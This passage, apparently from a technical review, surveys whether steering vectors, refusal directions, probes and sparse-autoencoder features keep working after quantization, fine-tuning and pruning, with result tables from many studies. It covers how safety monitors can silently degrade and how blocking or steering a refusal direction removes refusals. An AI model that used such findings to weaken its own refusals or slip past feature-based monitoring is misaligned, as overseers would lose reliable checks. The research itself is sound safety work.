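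Under HQQ, the direction this training added to the activations had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with its 16-bit version. Random noise of the same size preserved the direction about equally well, but the noise never strengthened the preference and in some runs weakened it considerably. Masud and Shefa didn't report this measurement for NF4. The result also concerns a preference stored in the weights, whereas a steering vector is added to the activations at a fixed size, which rounding the weights can't shrink. Later layers could still respond differently to the added vector, so a high cosine similarity can't replace a test of the steered output.

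### Stored vectors on NF4 models

Makarov ran that test for toxicity on the base models Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The simplest method added a difference-of-means vector, computed from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, at the middle layer. At α = 1, it added the full difference between the two averages. The other methods, called clustered maps, cluster each class's activations and match toxic clusters with non-toxic ones. Each token then gets a mixture of the resulting vectors, usually with more weight on the clusters nearest to it.

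Makarov fitted each map twice, once on the full-precision model and once on the NF4 model, and applied both versions to the NF4 model. The models continued 3,000 prompts from a collection of web text that tends to provoke toxic output, and a classifier scored the continuations. Both versions used the same strength, α, which suits this question because an operator who keeps an old map also keeps its strength.

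The 24 comparisons between stored and refitted versions covered four methods, three strengths and two models. For the plain vector and two of the clustered maps, toxicity never differed significantly between the two versions after correction for multiple tests. For the remaining map, the refitted version left more toxicity than the stored one in four of six comparisons. Makarov attributes this to the map's unstable design, since changing the random seed alone moved the map about as much as NF4 quantization did.

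Makarov says the result shows no evidence of a penalty but does not prove equivalence. Given the 95% intervals for the plain vector and the two stable maps, a stored version could still leave extra toxicity equal to 14% of what the plain vector leaves at full precision. Makarov's full-precision scores, with α = 3 in the first two rows and α = 1 in the last two, show how much that would be.

| Model and strength | Toxicity without steering | Toxicity with plain vector | Share removed | Share removed with the 14% penalty |
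|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, α = 3 | 0.167 | 0.025 | 85% | 83% |
| Granite-3.1-2B, α = 3 | 0.213 | 0.050 | 76% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-2B, α = 1 | 0.167 | 0.092 | 45% | 38% |
| Granite-3.1-2B, α = 1 | 0.213 | 0.124 | 42% | 33% |

The largest loss consistent with the intervals is therefore small at high strength but more noticeable at low strength. Stored maps also worked under INT8, but Makarov didn't refit any maps there for comparison. At α = 3, the best clustered map removed 88% to 92% of the quantized models' toxicity under both formats.

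The small penalty makes sense because NF4 changed the vector by only 11% to 13% of its length. Makarov estimates that fitting the more stable maps on an entirely new set of comments would change their average push by a similar amount. If so, an operator who accepts a vector from one sample of comments has little reason to reject it because of NF4 alone.

NF4 also made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12% for Granite and 8% for Gemma, although the Gemma increase was not significant after correction. As with Mistral's math scores, comparing steering methods on the quantized model doesn't reveal this change, so the operator also has to compare the unsteered model before and after quantization.

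Makarov's measurements also have limits. The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments used to compute the vectors, so steering may partly remove what this classifier detects rather than toxicity in general. Continuations had at most 50 tokens, and Makarov refitted each map only once. In one comparison, text generated with the stored version of the best map was slightly more repetitive than text generated with the refitted version.

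### Untested behaviors, sizes and formats

Toxicity is the only behavior with a published comparison between stored and refitted vectors on a quantized model. Varshney applied full-precision refusal directions to quantized versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and collected 45,000 answers, but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the automatic refusal classifier against human judgment. Varshney does report that removing the stored direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful prompts at every precision. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the stored direction works less well at 4 bits. Bhandari and Wade dropped refusal from their plan and were still collecting data on sycophancy and truthfulness.

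None of these studies tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and the comparison of stored and refitted vectors covers only models up to about 2 billion. Bhandari and Wade left testing stored vectors on their 7–9B models to later work. The cosine similarities they measured suggest that most of these vectors would work well, with Llama under NF4 the most doubtful case.

Both steering studies used only the INT8 and NF4 formats of one software library, bitsandbytes. Steering has not been tested in this way under GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant, rotation-based quantizers or formats below 4 bits. Results for NF4 may not hold for other 4-bit formats, since HQQ and NF4 had quite different effects on the panda preference. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) also found that unsteered refusal rates shifted in some 4-bit versions of the same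 chat model but not in others, while no 8-bit version showed a significant shift after correction.

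## Do steering vectors still work after fine-tuning?

Steering vectors often keep working after fine-tuning, but with less effect, and the size of the loss is hard to predict. Fine-tuning can rotate a concept's direction much further than quantization does, and it also changes the later layers that respond to the vector. Few experiments have applied a stored vector to a fine-tuned model and measured the result. Most studies instead track how the refusal direction moves during training.

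### Reasoning vectors moved between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest direct test in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze the model, added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, and trained these vectors with reinforcement learning to help the model solve more math problems, rather than computing them from contrasting texts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score on six math benchmarks to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% they got by training all the weights.

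They then inserted each set of vectors, unchanged and without any learned map, into related models of the same width and depth. They report a normalized gain:

(score with the donor's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with the recipient's own vectors − score without vectors)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, and a negative value means they lowered the score.

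| Recipient | Score without vectors → with its own | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5% → 22.7% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 13.4% → 23.8% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 11.3% → 34.1% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0% → 36.4% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 35.8% → 38.9% | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
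| Qwen2.5-7B math | 14.3% → 42.8% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.9% → 9.2% | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 3.3% → 21.8% | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers helped, and the median transfer kept about a third of the gain. An operator who keeps an old vector after an update is transferring it from a base model to a descendant. Transfers from the base model to an instruct version kept 55% to 94% of the gain, but those to a math version kept 32% to 36%. Transfers between the instruct and math versions, which both descend from the base model, kept at most 31%.

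The one negative value, −0.34, is a loss of only one percentage point, because the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B was already good at math and its own vectors added just 3.1 points. The 0.05 for vectors moved from that model to the math version is a clearer failure, because they recovered 1.5 of a possible 28.5 points.

One of the successes disappeared when the chat template changed. In the table, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B used the same plain-text template as the base model, and the base model's vectors raised its score from 3.3% to 17.0%. When Sinii and colleagues gave it a template with its own chat markers, it scored 11.8% without vectors and 11.7% with them. An update that changes the template could therefore disable a vector that would otherwise still work.

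The gains may also overstate how much of the models' reasoning carried over. The researchers sampled answers from the model's probabilities, which lowers untrained models' scores. Always choosing the most likely token raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 14.3% to 24.8% without any vectors. They also found that the vector at this model's last layer mainly makes it more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt recovered about three quarters of that vector's benefit. Simple effects like this could account for part of what transferred.

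In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) instead transferred a difference-of-means vector between models. They extracted it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by comparing activations where the model pauses to reflect or changes its approach with those where it continues calculating. Steering away from reflection shortened the answers. They then applied the same vector to two models that other developers had made by training this one further with reinforcement learning.

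| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500, unsteered → steered | Reflection words per answer, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% → 78.4% | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% → 81.6% | 76.9 → 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% → 81.2% | 35.1 → 14.5 |

The accuracy gains depend partly on the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since a model that reflects less is more likely to finish within it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered source model solved only 18% of the problems. Counts of reflection words measure the intended effect more directly. The vector removed 73% of these words in the source model, 48% in Nemotron and 59% in DeepScaleR, so it was weaker in the two recipients but still worked well. Zhuang and colleagues didn't extract new vectors from the recipients, so we don't know whether those would have done better.

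This may also have been an easy test. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone had barely changed the activations of several other models.

Transfers of this kind go back at least to 2024, when Yuanpu Cao and colleagues applied vectors trained on Llama-2-7B-chat to Vicuna-7B, another model fine-tuned from Llama 2.

### How the refusal direction moves during training

The refusal direction drifts throughout fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general instructions. At several points during the ten epochs (passes through the data), they extracted a new refusal direction at each layer and compared it with the original. The direction changed most sharply in the first epoch, so even a short training run can cause drift. The drift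 grew with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen it was largest in the middle layers and also strong in the deep ones.

The training method affects where the direction ends up. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
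- the same, with written-out reasoning before each safety decision;
- ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and training with reasoning each produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. In all three model families, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. So two chat models from the same base can need different steering vectors even if they learned to refuse from much the same data.

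Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the direction's angle, length and causal effect separately. They trained chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Some runs also used 500 safety-related examples (350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that resembled them). On these examples, the model learned to give the supplied answers, to match the original model's output scores, or both.

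The length is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. To measure the causal effect, the researchers blocked the model's current refusal direction and counted how many of 60 harmful prompts the model stopped refusing. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Cosine with original direction | Length relative to original | Refusals lost when the direction is blocked | Harmful requests answered |
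|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 1.000 | 100% | 42% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks only | 0.737 | 72% | −29% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and supplied answers | 0.718 | 84% | 19% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and output matching | 0.976 | 101% | 32% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and both | 0.960 | 99% | 30% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1.000 | 100% | 69% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks only | 0.891 | 88% | 65% | 38% |
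| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and supplied answers | 0.827 | 91% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and output matching | 0.995 | 101% | 71% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and both | 0.992 | 100% | 54% | 1% |

The −29% means the model refused slightly more often when the direction was blocked. It had refused only 15% of these prompts before, so the change amounts to two or three extra refusals.

The angle is a poor indicator of whether a model has become safer or less safe. Task training alone turned Mistral's direction by about 43° and raised harmful compliance to 70%, while adding the supplied answers turned it by about 44° and cut harmful compliance to 1%. However, Du and colleagues regard drift as one cause of lost safety, and their own experiments with limiting it support that for ordinary fine-tuning.

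A steering vector's length affects how strongly it steers. After task training alone, Mistral's refusal direction shrank from 2.89 to 2.08, or 72% of its earlier length. An operator who steers with the full difference between the averages would therefore add a stored vector 39% longer than a new one. In this case, the direction also rotated, which offsets nearly all of the extra length along the new direction. The stored vector's component along that direction is 0.737 × 2.89, or 2.13, close to the new vector's 2.08. But the stored vector also has a component of 1.95 at right angles to the new direction, and the effect of that component is unknown.

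### Why a high cosine does not guarantee the same effect

For a small push, a steering vector changes a behavior by approximately

α(g·v)

where g is the gradient, which gives the behavior's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. The later layers determine g, and fine-tuning can change them. The cosine between an old and a new steering vector compares two versions of v and leaves g out. If fine-tuning halves the later layers' response to v, the old vector has half its effect even when the cosine is exactly 1.

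Small rotations can also matter more than they seem to. At a cosine of 0.99, the old vector has a component at right angles to the new one that is 14% of its length. If the later layers responded seven times as strongly, per unit length, to that component as to the new vector, and with the opposite effect, it would cancel the intended effect. This is unlikely in a real model, but it is possible even with a cosine that high.

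In experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the refusal direction's causal effect didn't track how far fine-tuning turned the direction. On Llama, training with both safety methods left the direction almost unmoved, at a cosine of 0.992, but the share of refusals that depended on it fell from 69% to 54%. Task training alone turned the direction further, to a cosine of 0.891, but the share was still 65%. With only 60 test prompts, the gap between 54% and 65% could be partly noise.

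The result for Llama with supplied answers is much stronger. Only 6% of its refusals still depended on the direction, although the direction had turned by 34°, about as much as the safety direction in Tsatsos's distilled models, where frozen probes kept most of their separation. The same contrast appeared with three different random seeds for one of the task orders. The model evidently refused by some other route. Adding the direction might still cause a refusal, because blocking it only tests whether refusal needs it. Neither this study nor the one by Du and colleagues tested whether the original model's vector could still steer the fine-tuned one.

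Sinii and colleagues also found that the later layers matter, in this case within a single model. They trained one vector at a time at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With most vectors in the second half of the network, the model scored between 35% and 40%, but with those at layers 23 and 24 it scored only about 21%. They traced the lower scores to the normalization at the start of layer 25.

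### Steering merged into the weights

An operator can build some kinds of steering into a model's weights, so that they work without extra code at run time. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits survive later training. They used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two edits, one that reduced refusals and one that made answers shorter. They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

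The edit to refusal lost 69% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning but only 2% after RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training pushed against the edited behavior, which depends on the data and the algorithm. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an ICLR 2026 paper with the same design, similarly reports that steering persisted when the training data didn't contradict it.

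Further training removed most of the edit's effect on refusal, even though the edit itself was still in the weights. On average, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had changed. The part of the training update that lay along the steering direction was also almost perpendicular to the original weight pattern, with a cosine of 0.071. The ICLR paper suggests that the models developed other pathways around the edit. Checking only the weights would therefore not have revealed that the steering had lost most of its effect.

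This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing steering before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A vector added at run time would probably face the same problem, because the later layers can change to counteract it too. But it could do better or worse than a merged edit. The model trains with the merged edit in place and can learn to compensate for it, whereas a run-time vector may be switched off during training.

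### Side effects in fine-tuned models

A vector can also keep its influence on a model but change the wrong outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, used steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, a difference that combined scores hid.

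Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, which means that they vary mostly along a few shared directions. Steering along one concept's direction would then also change the activations for other concepts. Whether or not they are right, an operator should check some outputs that the vector isn't supposed to change after each update.

The side effects can also depend on how developers trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues steered their three versions of Llama-3.1-8B toward refusal and tested them on 200 questions from MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

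| Steering strength | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| α = 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| α = 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

At α = 5, the version trained with reasoning had fallen to chance. The other two were well below chance, which suggests that they often failed to give a valid answer. A steering strength tuned on one version would therefore be a poor default for another.

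The intended effect also varied between fine-tuned versions. Steering Gemma-2-9B toward refusal at α = 20 reduced successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points in the version trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the supervised version. Each version was steered at the five layers where the refusal direction was largest. MMLU accuracy stayed stable in both.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and general knowledge overlap more in Llama's activations than in Gemma's. A difference in activation size may be a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. Bhandari and Wade measured far larger activations in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.1-8B, so the same α shifts Gemma's activations much less relative to their size.

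### Training that holds a direction still

Developers can also try to prevent drift while they fine-tune a model. The method of Du and colleagues, called ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss. If r is the original refusal direction and δ is the change in an activation since training began, the new loss is

L = L_task + λ·Σ|r·δ|

where the sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since r·δ is also the change in the score of a frozen probe with weights r, the method should help such probes on texts like the training data. It constrains a steering vector less directly, because the later layers can still change their response to r.

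A strong penalty throughout training reduced harmful answers further but also limited what the model learned. The researchers therefore applied the penalty only in the first part of training, when drift is fastest, and then trained normally. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then accuracy on 500 reasoning questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early penalty | Early penalty and safety examples |
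|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6%, 41.6% | 61%, 66.0% | 20%, 66.4% | 13%, 67.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6%, 73.6% | 71%, 76.6% | 38%, 77.0% | 9%, 76.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19%, 63.4% | 69%, 75.0% | 34%, 75.6% | 18%, 76.0% |

Measured accuracy differs from that of ordinary fine-tuning by at most five questions out of 500. The safety examples don't explain all of the benefit. On Llama-2-7B, they reduced the attack success rate to 35% without the penalty and 13% with it. The early penalty stage makes training longer, and its best length differs between models. The main metrics don't include refusals of harmless requests, which protecting the refusal direction could plausibly increase.

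In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) protect several refusal directions at once. They freeze the original weights and train small edits to the activations at selected layers. They penalize the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by the protected directions, but the model can still learn its task in the remaining dimensions.

In the main test of RefusalGuard, fine-tuning four models with LoRA on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate to between 68% and 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. With RefusalGuard, the rate stayed between 1% and 7%.

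RefusalGuard reduced accuracy more than ProCon did. It scored 9 to 10 percentage points lower than LoRA on the GSM8K math problems and about 6 to 7 points lower on two other benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, GSM8K accuracy was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the penalty, because the two methods also differ in what they train. The accuracy results don't include a comparison with the same activation edits and no penalty, which would settle the question.

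Output matching doesn't refer to any direction, but it may keep one stable with less compute. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, it kept the cosine with the original refusal direction at 0.976 on Mistral and 0.995 on Llama, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as without it. Refusals of harmless but alarming prompts on the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 13% to 18% on Mistral and from 72% to 75% on Llama. The method also preserves the original model's faults. Mistral still answered 47% of harmful requests, compared with 52% before any fine-tuning.

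## Do sparse features survive quantization and pruning?

At 8 bits, nearly all SAE features fire on the same tokens as before quantization. With fewer bits, individual features degrade well before probes or steering vectors fail, though the main evidence for this comes from simulated rounding that is cruder than the 4-bit formats people deploy. An SAE trained on the original model can reconstruct a pruned model's activations well, but good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the individual features survived.

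### Features scored one by one

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through a model before and after rounding its weights, then fed both sets of activations to the same frozen SAE. The test on Gemma-2-2B used 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and an SAE with 16,384 features on the layer 12 residual stream. The test on Pythia-70M, a research model about 30 times smaller, used 200,000 tokens and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 4.

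Each feature then has two lists of values, one from each version of the model. Duan scored each feature by the correlation c between its two lists, and classed it as surviving if c was above 0.9, degraded if between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if below 0.5. Duan counted only features that fired on more than 1 token in 1,000 at full precision, which left 7,144 in Gemma and 5,688 in Pythia.

The rounding used one scale for each output channel, meaning all the weights that produce one output number. With b bits, the distance between neighboring levels is

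s = max|W| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where max|W| is the largest weight in the channel. Each weight moves to the nearest level. There are 127 levels above zero at 8 bits but only 7 at 4 bits.

| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: survived / degraded / damaged | Change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: survived / degraded / damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% / 0.9% / 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% / 1.7% / 0% | +1.0% |
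| 7 | 81.3% / 18.7% / 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% / 13.7% / 0% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% / 48.7% / 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% / 36.6% / 1.0% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% / 66.4% / 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% / 49.5% / 12.6% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% / 32.9% / 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% / 47.8% / 37.7% | +371.1% |

Rounding to as few as 6 bits blurred many features but damaged almost none. The paper's title refers to Gemma at 7 bits, whose perplexity improved although almost a fifth of its features degraded. A release check based on perplexity would have passed this model. As a control, Duan compared full-precision Pythia with itself, and every feature scored 1, so the measurement itself doesn't introduce changes.

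### What the cut-offs mean

Suppose rounding adds independent noise to a feature's value x, and the variance of the noise is ν times the variance of x. The covariance between the old and new values is then just the variance of x, and the correlation is

c = 1/√(1 + ν)

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to ν = 0.23, so a feature survives only if the noise variance is below about 23% of the feature's own variance. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to ν = 3, so a damaged feature has noise variance more than three times its signal variance.

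If a rare feature is either off or on at one fixed value, and fires equally often before and after rounding, its correlation is almost exactly the share of its firings before rounding that recur on the same tokens. At the 0.9 cut-off, one firing in ten has moved to a different token, and at the 0.5 cut-off, half have.

The upper cut-off is strict, and many features lie close to it. On Gemma, the median correlation was 0.971 at 8 bits, 0.950 at 7 and 0.903 at 6. Survival fell from 99% to 51% over that range, although the median fell by only 0.07, because the 6-bit median was almost exactly at the cut-off. On Pythia at 6 bits, a cut-off of 0.8 would have raised survival from 62% to 80%, and one of 0.95 would have lowered it to 44%. The losses at 4 bits don't depend on the cut-off in this way. Gemma's median correlation at 4 bits was 0.451, which corresponds to almost four times as much noise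 as signal.

The noise model fits some of the data very well. Removing one bit roughly doubles the distance between quantization levels, which should quadruple the noise variance. When Duan repeated the test at layer 2 of Pythia, the median correlations corresponded to noise of 0.08%, 0.30%, 1.2% and 5.1% of the signal variance at 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits, which is very close to quadrupling with each bit removed. On Gemma, the noise only about doubled with each bit removed between 8 and 6 bits, so independent rounding noise doesn't fully describe that result.

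Correlation, like AUC, doesn't change when a feature's values are all shifted or rescaled, so anyone who flags text when a feature exceeds a threshold would have to check that threshold separately.

### Which features blur

Duan predicted which features would survive 6-bit quantization using a logistic regression on four measurements from the full-precision model: how rarely a feature fires, its mean value, its peak value and the ratio of peak to mean. On features held out from training, the regression reached an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

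A feature's peak value was the best single predictor of whether it survived. Among Gemma's features, 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. On Pythia the figures were 13% and 96%. This makes sense if rounding adds roughly the same amount of noise to every feature, because that noise is smaller relative to a strong feature's variance.

Features that fire often were more likely to fail than rare ones. Rarity also had the largest weight in the regression, but the weights are hard to interpret. The logarithm of the peak-to-mean ratio equals the logarithm of the peak minus the logarithm of the mean, so different weights on these three predictors can give the same predictions.

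The comparison also leaves out features that fire on at most 1 token in 1,000, including any that never fire. These make up 56% of Gemma's dictionary and 83% of Pythia's. A feature for harmful requests would probably be among them, since Wikipedia articles contain few such requests.

Duan tested whether rounding harms different features than magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning 17.5% of Pythia's weights and about 16% of Gemma's gave roughly the same perplexity as rounding to 6 bits. At those levels, the two methods harmed largely the same features. The Jaccard overlap (the number of features that failed under both methods divided by the number that failed under either) was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma.

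On Gemma, 61% of features failed under pruning and 49% under rounding, so the overlap couldn't have been higher than about 0.79. The actual figure is close to that limit because practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. On Pythia, about 94% did. Which features fail seems to depend mainly on how strong they are, and less on the compression method.

### How far the numbers carry over

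A deployed 4-bit format should do less damage than the table suggests. In the simulation, a single outlier weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole channel. Common formats give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale, and methods such as GPTQ also correct for rounding errors. In *QQQ* (2024), a study of models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.36 with one scale per channel and 5.86 with one per group, before any further correction.

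Quantizing to 4 bits still noticeably degrades small models. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025), which used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, going from 8 to 4 bits raised perplexity by 3% on the 14B model, from 8.63 to 8.88, but by 17% on the 1.7B model. In Duan's simulation, the closest matches to a 17% rise are Gemma at 5 bits, where 28% of features survived, and Pythia at 6 bits, where 62% did. So a good 4-bit format on a small model might leave between a quarter and two thirds of the features above the cut-off, instead of 12%. This is a rough guess, and it relies on perplexity, the measure that Duan's study calls into question.

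*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the release that supplied the Gemma SAE, tested a mild reduction in precision by switching both the model and the SAE from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16. The loss after inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model hardly changed.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) tested deployed 8-bit and NF4 formats and found no drastic change, but it studied neurons, the individual hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. In the first layer of Phi-2, 21.5% of neurons stayed close to zero on every input at all three precisions. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to answers varied more, falling from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 under NF4 in Mistral-7B and rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. Such counts can stay the same even when the neurons being counted change, so they don't contradict the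 blurring of individual SAE features.

Feature survival also depends heavily on depth. At 6 bits, 99.95% of Pythia's features survived at layer 2, compared with 62% at layer 4. Duan takes the results from a second layer as a sign that the finding isn't specific to one read-out site. The trend is in the same direction at both layers, but its size differs so much that a survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing the layer. Rounding errors from each block probably add up as the residual stream passes through the model. The Gemma results cover only layer 12.

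The Gemma result has a more serious problem, which is that the model performed far too badly even without rounding. Its perplexity was 459, while Pythia-70M, with a thirtieth of the parameters, reached 68 on the same text. The models' different tokenizers can't explain such a gap. Duan cut Gemma's text into blocks of 256 tokens, which leaves little context at the start of each block. Perplexity fell to 46 in a second evaluation with windows of 2,048 tokens. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) reports lower values, about 8.5 to 13, for compressed versions of a Gemma model of similar size.

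So something besides the short blocks was probably wrong with the way Gemma ran. Gemma models are sensitive to a missing beginning-of-text token, which could produce numbers like these. The improvement at 7 bits is reproducible. It was between 6.3% and 6.7% in five samples of text, and it also appeared in the second evaluation, where even the 6-bit model's perplexity was 3.5% better than the original's. But rounding may help a model that is running incorrectly for reasons that don't apply to one that is running correctly. On Pythia, perplexity rose at every step, and by 6 bits it had risen enough to alert most operators. The claim that perplexity can miss damage to features is plausible, but its most striking example comes from a model that probably wasn't running correctly.

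### Why a probe can hold while single features blur

These results seem to conflict with Duan's probe benchmark, in which frozen probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B almost never had a large drop in AUC under INT8 or NF4. NF4's gentler rounding explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from differences in how probes and sparse features are scored and in what each one sums.

The scoring is much more lenient for probes than for features. In the earlier bell-curve example, noise that adds 23% to the variance within each class is enough to fail a feature, but it lowers a probe's AUC only from 0.983 to 0.972. The benchmark counted a drop as large only if it was at least 0.05. To cause a drop that large in this example, the noise would need as much variance as the original scores have within each class, and the new scores within each class would then correlate only about 0.71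 with the old ones.

A probe can also average out noise, because it adds up evidence from the whole activation. Suppose k features rise and fall together with a concept, and each has independent noise with ν times the variance of its signal. In their sum, the signal variance grows as k² but the noise variance only as k, so the correlation with the old sum is

c = 1/√(1 + ν/k)

With ν = 3, each feature alone would correlate 0.5 with its old value, which is the threshold for counting as damaged. The sum of 20 such features would still correlate 0.93 with its old value and would count as having survived.

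The noise in different features is unlikely to be fully independent, because Gemma's SAE computes all 16,384 features from the same 2,304 numbers. If the features shared a tenth of their noise variance, the correlation of the sum would be 0.83. Summing also doesn't help if only one feature carries the concept.

The SAE's threshold makes individual features less stable, since a small change can switch one off completely. A similar feature may then start firing in its place. If so, the SAE's reconstruction barely changes, but anyone monitoring the original feature will see it stop firing.

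This explanation is an inference, since nobody has yet tested a probe and an SAE on the same quantized model. If it is right, a monitor that relies on one named feature is riskier on a quantized model than a probe trained on the full activation, and a classifier that combines many features should fall in between.

We can infer less about steering from the blurring, because Duan measured only the SAE's encoder. Steering with a feature adds its stored decoder direction to the residual stream and doesn't use the feature's value. Makarov's stored toxicity vectors worked well on NF4 models, and a decoder direction might too. Duan ran no interventions and names them as the next step.

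### Old dictionaries on pruned models

Two studies applied SAEs trained on an original model to pruned versions of it, and both concluded that the SAEs remain usable. Both used Wanda, a pruning method that needs no retraining. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the attention matrices and in most of the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model with a new one trained from scratch on the pruned model's activations. At layer 12 of Gemma, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider for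 the attention output, where the old SAE explained 80.2% and the new one 85.9%.

The old SAE also preserved the pruned model's predictions better than the new SAE did. Replacing the residual stream with the old SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the new one. Setting a quarter of the old SAE's own weights to zero made almost no difference.

However, the new SAE may not have been very good, perhaps because it had too little training, so matching it may be only a modest result. On a test that uses features of the feed-forward output to change which country the model places a city in without changing other facts about the city, the new SAE scored 0.19 and the old one 0.55. Gupte and colleagues tested only pruning and left quantization to future work.

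In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) also applied published SAEs to pruned models. The table shows the share of variance that the old SAE failed to explain and the model's own perplexity.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Variance unexplained by the old SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 822 | 1.6% |
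| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | Over 1 million | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 410 | 26.7% |
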